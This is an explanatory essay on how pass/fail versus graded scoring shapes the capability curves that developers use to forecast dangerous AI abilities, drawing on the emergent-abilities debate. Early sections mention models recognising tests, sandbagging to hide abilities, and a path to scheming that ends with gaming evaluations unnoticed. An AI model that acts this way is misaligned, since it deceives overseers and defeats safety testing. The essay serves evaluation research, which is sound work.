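# How the choice of score shapes warning curves for dangerous AI capabilities

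## What a capability curve is meant to warn of

Companies that build large language models, and the government institutes that inspect them, test each new model for abilities that could contribute to serious harm. Many of these tests measure a *precursor*, a milder ability that a system would need before it could cause a given serious harm. Testers score the precursor in one model after another and plot the scores against the models' size, training compute or release date to produce a *capability curve*. They do this hoping to see a dangerous level approaching while there is still time to act. Whether they get that time depends a good deal on how they turn a model's answers into numbers, because the same answers can produce a curve that rises gradually or one that jumps.

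Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, took the idea of a precursor from event-tree analysis, which nuclear engineers use to lay out how an accident could unfold. They describe precursors as "but for" skills, simpler skills without which the harmful act is impossible. Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief needs to pick locks, which takes steady hands and some knowledge of how locks work, and before that must be able to see or feel the vault. The most basic precursors give the earliest warning but are weak evidence of danger, since surgeons and violinists also need steady hands. Precursors closer to the theft are stronger evidence but leave less time to respond.

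Recognising a test is one precursor that evaluators track in AI systems. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only during the test, or do badly on purpose to hide what it can do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures the ability to tell evaluation from deployment (ordinary use after release), and distinguishes it from a model's propensity to wonder about tests unprompted and act on the conclusion. A high score on any precursor shows that a model could do something, but doesn't show whether it will.

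Another capability is *situational awareness*, which the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) uses to mean a model's knowledge of its identity and circumstances, together with its ability to draw inferences from that knowledge and act on them. A question such as "which company trained you?" tests a small part of it. Pistillo and Stix sketch a path to *scheming*, in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Their path starts with the system reasoning about itself and ends with it gaming evaluations unnoticed.

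Capability curves are also meant to warn of the ability to carry out long tasks alone, which a system would need to cause any many-step harm without human help. Pistillo and Stix record that by late 2024, Anthropic counted designing and executing coherent strategies among the simpler precursors to its autonomy threshold, and OpenAI's list included problem solving and acquiring resources.

Developers plot scores for many models because they want to know about models they have not built yet. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reconstructs the warning procedure from the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The developer works out how future systems could cause harm, picks precursors that should appear before the harmful ability does, designs tasks that stand in for those precursors, and tries to get the current model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer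 stops development or deployment until it has taken sufficient precautions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version. The company defines the capability level at which misuse could occur, maps it to a measurable test score, and schedules protections according to forecasts of when models will reach that level.

The *danger level* is the level of a precursor at which the harm in question becomes feasible. The *alarm level* is a lower level, set in advance by the developer, at which the developer acts. *Lead time* is the time between the alarm and the danger level being reached. A *false alarm* is an alarm for an ability that does not then arrive.

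All of this requires the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability to be wider than the interval between tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe how this requirement could fail. A developer may test too rarely, so that models pass the danger level between two tests, or the precursor and the dangerous ability may arrive together, for instance because a third factor produces both. They think nobody can currently justify assuming a sufficient gap. Shah and colleagues explicitly rely on a related assumption of "approximate continuity", that gradual increases in compute and research effort should not produce large discontinuous jumps in general capabilities. Even if that holds, a model's overall competence could grow evenly while one particular skill, possibly the one being monitored, appears suddenly.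 In 2022 two groups of researchers reported that this was happening.

### The 2022 claim of emergent abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) notes that a language model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Individual skills did not improve as smoothly. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion model managed 8% and the 175-billion model 80%. The paper compares this to the weather, where single days are harder to predict than seasonal averages.

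A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot, performance stays at chance until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above chance. They collected cases from several model families, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, count 137 emergent abilities and report that researchers still use this definition more than any other.

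*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) disputes the claim that these models have emergent abilities, and splits emergence into two properties. *Sharpness* means that an ability seems to go from absent to present all at once. *Unpredictability* means that it does so at a scale nobody could foresee. A change can be sharp but predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature. Unpredictability is the more serious problem for warning, because a developer who knew at what scale a sharp jump would occur could prepare for it.

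Word in Context, a test of word meaning, illustrates the unpredictable part. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on it even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the architectural changes GPT-3's developers had proposed. More scale had been enough, so the flat line did not reflect a limit of the design, but no one could have known that from the plot.

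These examples are harmless, but people concerned with safety worried that a harmful ability might arrive in the same way. Ganguli and colleagues raised this concern themselves, and Wei and colleagues listed inadvertent deception and harmful content synthesis among the risks that might exist only in future models. If every model so far scores at chance and the next one is competent, the lead time is zero, and the developer learns of the ability by testing a finished model. How bad that is depends on the harm. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a late discovery can still be enough to prevent misuse by outsiders, because the developer can decline to release the model, provided that nobody steals it. If the system itself works against its developers, training it and using it internally may already be dangerous.

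Some of the alarm may rest on a measurement artefact. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that pass/fail scoring creates the sharp rises in capability curves. Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility but judged it an incomplete explanation.

### Ability, score and harm

The dispute is hard to follow without distinguishing ability, score and harm. The *ability* is what a model can do. The *score* is the number that testers compute from its answers. The *harm* is the damage that a person or the model itself could do with the ability. Each can change suddenly or gradually, whether or not the others do the same.

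A model's score can rise sharply without any change to the model. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded with 5% of one class of software flaw. When another project ran the same model inside a better software framework, it succeeded with 71% in a single attempt and with all of them over several attempts. The testers had become better at drawing out an ability the model already had.

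A model's ability can also change abruptly while its average score hardly changes, if the model switches to a new way of solving the task. Berti and colleagues say that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as the physicist Philip Anderson understood it, and they would look for a new mechanism inside the network instead.

Harm can grow at a different rate from the skill that causes it. A thief may get a little better at picking locks every week but steal nothing for months, until he can finally open the vault. A model may also acquire a skill in one step while the damage builds up slowly, because people have to discover the skill, get access to it and find a use for it. Setting a danger level therefore means converting a judgement about harm into a score, and that conversion can be wrong even when the score is accurate.

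People who confuse ability, score and harm may mistake steady progress for a jump. When a score stays near its minimum and then rises sharply, they conclude that the ability appeared suddenly, even though a different score would have shown it growing over several generations of models. They may then decide that warning is hopeless and stop monitoring.

Readers may also mistake a smooth curve for a sign of safety. A score that rises three points a year looks manageable, but the danger level may be only three points away. An average can also rise gradually while the model suddenly masters the few test items that matter. This mistake is the more serious one when the harm is irreversible.

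### From one answer to an alarm

Suppose a hypothetical test of situational awareness has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The tester asks the model which company trained it, and the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the right option and 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 to the wrong ones. The tester then applies a rule that turns this output into an item score. A *pass/fail score* gives 1 for full success and 0 for anything less, so this answer earns 0 because the option with the highest probability is wrong. A *graded score* gives credit for partial success or for the probability placed on the right answer, so this answer might earn 0.30.

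Next the tester averages the scores over all 200 items. If the model passes 90 of them, the average is 0.45, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The tester plots that average as one dot, which forms a curve with the dots for other models. Finally, somebody compares the newest dot with the alarm level, say 0.60, and decides whether to act or wait.

Every stage loses information. Pass/fail scoring discards how close the model came, and averaging discards which items it passed. The test also has a limited *resolution*, the smallest difference it can detect given its number of items and attempts. With one attempt at each of 200 items, the resolution is at best 1/200, or half a percentage point. There is no data between the dots. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) notes that when only five models cover many orders of magnitude of scale, a smooth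 but rapid rise can look like a break.

### The common scores and axes

Suppose a newer model, given the same question, assigns a probability of 0.38 to the right company and 0.36, 0.16 and 0.10 to the others. This modest change affects four common scores quite differently.

| Score | Definition | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of items passed; on a single item, 1 or 0 | 0 | 1 |
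| Probability of the answer | Probability that the model places on the right option | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Log-probability | Natural logarithm of that probability; 0 means certainty | −1.20 | −0.97 |
| Brier score | Squared error between the model's probabilities and what is true; lower is better | 0.70 | 0.55 |

When a model writes out its answer instead of picking an option, the usual pass/fail rule is *exact match*, which gives 1 if the output is identical to the target and 0 otherwise.

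Log-probability is most useful for tracking answers that the model almost never gives. Doubling an answer's probability always adds 0.69 to its log-probability, whether the probability goes from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.4 to 0.8, so progress is visible even while the answer is still rare. The cross-entropy loss, which Ganguli and colleagues described as falling smoothly, is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) with its sign reversed.

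The Brier scores in the table are $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)^2$, where $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. For a yes/no question, Schaeffer and colleagues keep only one of the two equal terms, which halves the score.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance across a set of cases, not on a single item. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model rates how much four transcripts look like tests, giving 0.9 and 0.6 to two real tests and 0.7 and 0.2 to two ordinary conversations. It ranks three of the four test-conversation pairs correctly (0.6 against 0.7 is the error), so its AUROC is 0.75. Li and colleagues found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89 across twelve models.

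The horizontal axis is a choice too, and there are five usual candidates:

- *Model size* counts parameters. It is the axis of *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), which tracks the recognition of tests.
- *Training compute* counts the arithmetic operations spent on training, in FLOPs. Wei and colleagues place GPT-3's jump in arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² of them.
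- *Training loss* lines models up by how well they predict text, whatever they cost to train. Wei and colleagues use a close relative, perplexity on a fixed body of text.
- *Training step* follows one model through its own training. On this axis researchers have seen "grokking", an abrupt gain partway through training on algorithmic tasks.
- *Release date* puts models in calendar order. Li and colleagues use it to show three successive Anthropic models at 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89.

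The same models can look quite different depending on whether they are plotted by size or by training compute. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its Gopher but took about as much compute to train, so the two are close together only when plotted by compute. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. A plot of those results by size would seem to show an ability that disappears as models grow.

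Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much compute its next model will use, so compute is a convenient axis for forecasting. Only a date axis gives lead time in months, but it combines the effects of everything developers changed between releases.

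## How pass/fail scoring turns steady improvement into a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a family of models can improve steadily and still produce a curve like GPT-3's on three-digit addition, because exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Their paper won an outstanding paper award in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Surveys such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cite it when they describe the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The argument rests on a short piece of algebra, and much of the later disagreement is about whether its assumptions hold for real models and tasks.

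### From falling loss to exact answers

The derivation begins with the cross-entropy loss per token, which tends to fall as a power law when developers build larger models. For a model with $N$ parameters,

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. Each tenfold increase in size then divides the loss by the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues use this form only for illustration. Their argument needs the loss to fall smoothly, and any smooth curve would do.

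Since the loss is a log-probability with its sign reversed, undoing the logarithm recovers the probability of the right token:

$$p(N) = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}.$$

Now suppose that a tester gives credit only when all $L$ tokens of an answer are right. If the model's chance of getting one token right does not depend on how it did on the others, the chances multiply:

$$\text{exact success}(N) \approx p(N)^L = e^{-L \cdot \text{loss}(N)}.$$

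The tester could count mistakes instead. *Token edit distance* is the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Leaving additions and deletions aside, its expected value is

$$\text{edit distance}(N) \approx L\,(1 - p(N)),$$

which is simply proportional to the error rate per token.

Suppose we use both scores to compare a family of models on problems with five-token answers, and the models' loss halves with every tenfold increase in size (an $\alpha$ of about −0.3).

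| Parameters | Loss per token | Probability of the right token | All five tokens right | Wrong tokens on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 37% | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 0.95 | 78% | 0.2 |

The loss halves with each row, and the number of wrong tokens falls from the start. Exact success stays under 2% for the first two models, then climbs by 12 to 24 percentage points per row. Someone who saw only the exact-match column would probably say the ability appeared at around a billion parameters.

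On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without changing its shape, because multiplying the loss by $L$ gives another power law with the same $\alpha$ and a larger $c$. The rise is therefore no steeper. In this family, a model needs about 210 times as many parameters to get five tokens right as often as a smaller model gets one token right, so more of the models that developers have trained will score near zero on longer answers.

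The hypothetical curve is also much gentler than the one Ganguli and colleagues reported for GPT-3. The share of sums GPT-3 got exactly right rose from 8% with the 13-billion-parameter model to 80% with the 175-billion-parameter model. If each answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, accuracy per digit rose from about 43% to 93%. (Some of the answers have four digits, but that changes the figures only a little.) Exact-match scoring therefore exaggerated the improvement, but the gain per digit is still large for a 13-fold increase in size.

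### A ten-step task

The same arithmetic applies to a task with several steps, which is closer to what evaluators worry about. Let $p$ be the per-step reliability, the probability that the model gets one step right, and suppose that a single mistake ruins the attempt. The completion rate for a ten-step task is then $p^{10}$. The table shows the completion rates of six successive hypothetical models on ten-step and 32-step tasks, and how many of the ten steps each model gets right if the tester grades every step separately.

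| Per-step reliability | Steps right, out of 10 | Completion rate, 10 steps | Completion rate, 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% | about 0 |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 3% | 0.001% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% | 0.08% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | 19% |
| 0.98 | 9.8 | 82% | 52% |

Raising per-step reliability from 0.50 to 0.80 increases the ten-step completion rate by 11 percentage points, and raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 adds another 49. At a reliability of 0.50, one more percentage point per step adds about 0.02 points to the completion rate, while at 0.95 it adds between 6 and 7. The average number of correct steps rises by 0.1 in both cases.

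A model completes an $L$-step task half the time when $p^L = 0.5$, so the per-step reliability it needs is $p = 0.5^{1/L}$. This is 0.933 for ten steps and 0.979 for 32 steps, which allows error rates of 6.7% and 2.1% per step. The tolerable error rate is approximately 0.69 divided by the number of steps, so a task three times as long requires an error rate about a third as high. A model that improves from 0.933 to 0.979 goes from 50% to about 80% completion on the ten-step task, and from 11% to 50% on the 32-step task.

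If a tester could measure both numbers exactly, the completion rate would give the same information as the reliability, since each can be calculated from the other. An alarm set at 3% completion would go off at the same time as one set at a reliability of 0.70. In practice, the completion rate gives worse warning for two reasons. People extend curves by eye, and the early part of the completion curve looks flat. A small test set may also record no completions whether the true rate is 3% or 0.1%.

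### Multiple choice as a step function

Many of the reported jumps came from multiple-choice tests. An item on these tests scores 0 until the model gives the right option a higher probability than the strongest wrong option, and 1 from then on. This threshold causes the jumps. Answer length can't explain them, because the answer is usually one token. In the earlier example about which company trained the model, a rise of 0.08 in the probability of the right company turned a fail into a pass. A much larger rise, say from 0.05 to 0.30, could have left the item at 0.

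*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the general form. Suppose an underlying score $Z$ changes smoothly with scale, but the test measures only whether $Z$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The reported ability is then the probability that $Z > \tau$, which can rise sharply even when $Z$ changes gradually.

How fast accuracy rises depends on how similar the items are. An item's margin is how far the right option scores above the strongest wrong one, and a new model might raise the average margin from −0.03 to +0.05. If the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, accuracy rises from 27% to 84%, because most items cross zero together. If the standard deviation is 0.20, the same improvement raises accuracy from 44% to 60%. A precursor test made of many variants of one question would be more likely to show an apparent jump than a varied one.

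Even on multiple-choice tasks, the threshold may not fully explain the jump. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) examined six tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 language-model tasks, on which accuracy improves suddenly. It tracked the models' perplexity on the right and wrong options separately. Accuracy rose sharply once perplexity on ordinary validation text fell below 8. In the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap in perplexity between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point. A graded score that compares the options would presumably have started rising faster there too, though less abruptly than accuracy.

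### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their account on GPT-3, because outsiders could query it. They used the four sizes then available, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the target had four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was smooth. As the formulas predict, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the target got longer, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. With a larger set of problems, even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

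I put more weight on the length results than on the smoothness. Four points are too few to show much about the shape of a curve, whereas the effect of length is a quantitative prediction that could easily have failed. It is also unclear what a small model has learned when its edit distance improves. A model that has learned only that sums of four-digit numbers have four or five digits will score better because its answers need fewer insertions and deletions, even if it is no better at adding.

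For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that a genuine change in a model should show up under every reasonable score, while an artefact should show up only under certain ones. To search for candidates they used an *emergence score*. With $y_i$ as the performance of the $i$-th model in order of size, it is

$$E = \frac{\operatorname{sign}\left(\arg\max_i y_i - \arg\min_i y_i\right)\left(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i\right)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i - y_{i-1})^2}}.$$

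The numerator is the difference between the best and worst results, counted as positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. The denominator is the size of a typical step between neighbouring models. A big overall gain gets a high score if most of the steps are tiny.

At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence by this measure. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list, the claimed emergent abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics. Two of those, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for over 92% of the claims.

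One weakness of the emergence score $E$ is that its denominator, the median step between models, mainly measures noise when most steps are close to zero. Suppose that six models score 0.25, 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.60. The range is 0.35 and the median step is 0.01, so $E$ is 35. For six models that climb evenly from 0.25 to 0.60, $E$ is 5. If the flat part of the first series wobbles by 0.002 instead of 0.01, $E$ rises to 175, although the jump is no bigger. For a series of 0.25, 0.26, 0.25, 0.26, 0.40 and 0.26, where one model got lucky and the next fell back, $E$ is 15.

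*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) traces the formula to BIG-Bench's creators, who called it "breakthroughness" and paired it with a "linearity" measure that divides by the root mean square of the steps. One large step raises the root mean square but not the median, so the first series above gets a linearity of 2.3 and the even climb gets 5. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that a high emergence score only suggests emergence, so they checked it against Wei's list.

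The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most claims of emergence would fall under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so the lack of emergence under the other metrics is still some evidence that the choice of metric matters. They also ran a more direct check on LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were available. When they switched the tasks on which LaMDA showed emergence from multiple-choice grading to the Brier score, the emergence disappeared.

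They also suspect that some of the jumps are due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper gives a million). With that many curves, a few would look like jumps by chance alone.

Their last test was to create jumps on purpose, in image-processing networks, where as far as they knew nobody had reported any:

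- They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, on a standard set of photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error fell below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild images suddenly.
- They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but the share of sequences with every character right rose sharply.
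- They repeated this with an older design, a convolutional network, on handwritten digits. The jump was clearest when they demanded several correct digits in a row and plotted only a few network sizes.

The vision experiments prove that scoring alone can produce a jump, but they don't prove that it caused the jumps in language models, particularly since the autoencoder result appears only at certain cutoffs, which the experimenters chose.

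In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called metric choice "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at NeurIPS, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that other abilities may really appear abruptly. The three tests support only the weaker claim. Zhao (2026) similarly holds that metrics or mixtures of tasks partly explain many jumps, but that some jumps are real. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Havlík argues that the dispute over metrics misses what emergence is, which he locates in how simple components work together inside the network.

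### Dependent steps and older models

The formula $p^L$ assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that each is equally likely to succeed. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are false but defend them as approximations that reproduce the reported curves. The approximations may be good enough for five-digit sums, but they become less reliable as tasks get longer.

The formula always underestimates completion when some attempts are harder than others. Imagine a ten-step task on which a model's reliability per step is 0.99 for half the attempts and 0.81 for the other half. Its average reliability is 0.90, for which the formula predicts 35% completion. The true rate is 51%, because about 90% of the easy attempts succeed. Differences in reliability between the steps of a single task have the opposite effect and lower completion below the prediction. The formula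 also fails when a model notices and repairs its own mistakes, since a wrong step no longer means that the whole attempt fails.

The risk of error also seems to be concentrated at particular points in an answer. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) studied this in mathematical reasoning by having a model continue many times from each token of a partial solution and recording how often it reached the right answer. At certain tokens, the success rate dropped by more than sampling noise would explain. The formula instead assumes that every token carries the same risk, so at 99.9% accuracy per token, a thousand-token solution would succeed 37% of the time. If a few tokens carry most of the risk, then $L$ should count only those tokens, and a tester can't determine their number from the length of the answer.

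The models are also old. Schaeffer and colleagues could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three of the families with claimed emergent abilities, and their experiments stop at GPT-3 and LaMDA. Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. It isn't obvious which per-token probability to track in such a model. Reading-group slides from Stanford (2026) raise this doubt, noting that many abilities people care about may not be smooth functions of per-token probability and that the argument needs an underlying scaling law. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that some continuous scores also jump in small networks.

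### When only complete success counts

Critics of Schaeffer and colleagues most often accept their algebra but question its relevance. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei agrees that softer scores often improve smoothly, but points out that people want exactly the right answer on many tasks. When the question is 15 + 23, an answer of 37 may be closer to 38 than −2.591 is. But he argues that giving 37 partial credit doesn't help test whether a model can add, and that any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, treats 37 and 98 as equally good attempts at 38, because each has one wrong digit.

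Wei also doubts that changing the score would remove every jump. He shows BIG-Bench results in which several partial-credit scores rise sharply at the same model size. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because partial-credit scores don't always rise gradually when a model improves steadily. BLEU, a common measure of overlap between texts, gives 0 to a perfect three-word answer because it multiplies by a count of matching four-word sequences, and a three-word answer has none. His other example is harder to attribute to the choice of score. On some tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. Raising a probability to a power cannot produce that pattern, because $p^L$ rises whenever $p$ does.

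The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a similar argument in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), comparing a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. Her jumps get steadily higher with training, but her probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. If the standard deviation of her jumps is 5 centimetres, raising her average from 90 to 110 centimetres raises her success rate from 2% to 98%. Barak agrees that measuring height would make the abrupt curve disappear, but he does not conclude that all emergent abilities are a mirage, because many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require several things to go right in sequence, and one error can ruin the rest.

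This objection seems right to me about harm. If a harm requires ten steps and completing only nine achieves nothing, the danger level should be set by the rate of completing all ten. Schaeffer and colleagues allow for this. They write that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and that they know of no study on whether people's judgements have such thresholds.

But a score can measure harm accurately and still be a poor guide to when that harm will become possible. Suppose only the two smallest models existed in the hypothetical family with five-token answers. They get 0.03% and 1.8% of answers exactly right, and a straight line through those results predicts 5% for the 10-billion model. A forecaster could instead extrapolate the loss, which halves with each tenfold increase in size, and then convert it into an exact score. This method predicts 37%, which matches the table.

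That forecast works because the example was built to follow the formula. Wei grants that a smooth substitute score would be very significant if people could use it to predict the sharp one, but when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. His group had found that loss improved in small models whose task scores were still near chance, but could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. Barak adds that people often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved the task.

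The three tests don't settle this, because they all rescored existing models. Schaeffer was more confident in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), where he says of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Seeing it coming would require a smooth score chosen in advance and a reliable way to predict success on the task from that score. Schaeffer and colleagues say only that continuous or linear scores are "probably better" for forecasting, and that anyone who prefers a sharp score may need a lot of data.

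The conversion can also magnify small forecasting errors. On a 32-step task, a forecaster who expects a per-step reliability of 0.97 will predict a completion rate of 38%. If the next model's reliability is 0.98 instead, it will complete the task 52% of the time. If the developer had set the danger level at 50%, the model would cross it even though the forecast of per-step reliability was off by only one percentage point.

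## What zero successes do and do not show

A forecaster needs some scores above zero to extrapolate from, and early models often have none on a hard pass/fail test. A model that fails all 100 attempts at a task may have no ability at all, or it may have a true success rate of 0.5%, since a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row 61% of the time.

If the true success rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability of $n$ straight failures is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

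$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

When a model succeeds in none of $n$ independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is roughly $3/n$ for large $n$. If the true rate were above the bound, more than 95% of such tests would record at least one success.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Per-step reliability this allows on a ten-step task |
|---|---|---|
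| 10 | 26% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.44 |

The last column uses the $p^{10}$ formula, in which one mistake ruins the attempt. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still be getting 87% of its steps right, and at 93% it would complete the task half the time. If the danger level is a 50% completion rate, ten failures are enough to show that this model hasn't reached it, but not that the next model won't. A thousand failures would leave a much wider margin between the model and the danger level.

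The bound also applies only to the prompts and software that the testers used. Better software can raise the same model's success rate, as it did for GPT-4 Turbo.

Testing too few model sizes causes a similar problem. Take the hypothetical family with five-token answers again, and suppose the developer trained only the models with 10 million, 100 million and 100 billion parameters. Their true exact-match rates are 0.03%, 1.8% and 61%. On a 50-item test, the smallest model will almost certainly score zero, and the middle one has a 40% chance of doing so. If both do, the curve shows zero, zero and about 61%. Adding items would correct the middle score but would not fill the gap between the two larger models, where the untrained models would have had true rates of 14% and 37%. Without them, any rising curve fits the gap, including a vertical step. Only more models can narrow it, and they help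 only if the test is large enough to give them scores above zero.

### More items, more attempts and log-probabilities

The simplest way to detect an ability too weak to show up on a small test is to use more test items. GPT-3's smallest version, for example, turned out to beat chance on a larger set of sums. Adding items is easy for arithmetic, where a program can write the problems, but expensive when experts have to write and check each one. Lowering the upper bound on the success rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 straight failures. On a four-option test, evaluators also have to distinguish a weak ability from guessing. With 200 items, the standard error around a score of 25% is 3 percentage points, so a model whose true score is 28% is hard to distinguish from one that guesses. It takes about 800 items to make that difference two standard errors.

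Repeating the same few problems is a poor substitute for testing more of them. Suppose a model can reliably solve 5% of all problems of a given type and none of the others. A tester who draws ten problems at random and tries each 20 times has a 60% chance of drawing none that the model can solve, and so of recording 0 successes in 200 attempts. The formula for the upper bound would then give 1.5%, well below the true 5%, because the 200 attempts are not independent.

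Repeated sampling helps when the success rate on each item is low but not zero. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced PassUntil, in which a model keeps answering an item until $r$ answers have passed. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and gave up on an item after about 100,000 attempts. They trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and in the small ones they found success rates of around $10^{-5}$, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

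On a set of coding problems and two BIG-Bench tasks, the results closely followed the exact-match formula from the previous section. Hu and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted that the 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve 5.987% of the coding problems. It solved 5.990%. This was the most accurate of four predictions, and the least accurate, on a task of naming films from emoji, was 19% too high. The largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so the predictions extrapolated only a short way.

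Results were less orderly on eight other tasks, in which Hu and colleagues asked models to pick up deliberately unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five, success accelerated relative to the formula. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of steps, each following the formula, would make growth slow down, so multi-step reasoning can't explain the acceleration. They suggest that larger models come to rely on a better internal mechanism, but call their evidence for this superficial.

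PassUntil is now mainly of historical interest, and it has several weaknesses:

- With $r = 1$, the estimate is too high on average, because a lucky success on the first attempt counts as a rate of 100%. For an item with a true rate of 1%, the average estimate is 4.7%. Setting $r = 2$ reduces this to 1.9%.
- The method needs an automatic check on every answer and a task on which guessing almost never works.
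- An item with a success rate of $10^{-5}$ takes 100,000 attempts on average, which is out of the question for a task that keeps a model busy for hours.

A tester who knows the correct answer can read the probability the model assigns to it instead of sampling. A single pass through the model can detect a probability of $10^{-6}$, whereas sampling would take about a million attempts to produce that answer once. This method requires access to token probabilities, which developers don't always give outsiders, and it works badly when there are many correct answers, as there are for most programs and explanations. Hu and colleagues point out that even the string "123" can be split into tokens in several ways, each with its own probability. They also found that items with the same loss could have different success rates. Loss improved their forecasts for the hardest items, but only after they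 had measured how it related to success on easier ones.

### Repeated attempts

Very low success rates matter because people can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 1% success rate that makes 100 attempts will succeed at least once with probability 63%. The upper bound at the start of this section comes from solving the same formula for $p$. After 100 straight failures, the upper bound is therefore a success rate that would give a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. Repetition is less useful to someone who can't tell which attempt worked, or who can't try again after a failure, such as a thief who sets off a vault's alarm.

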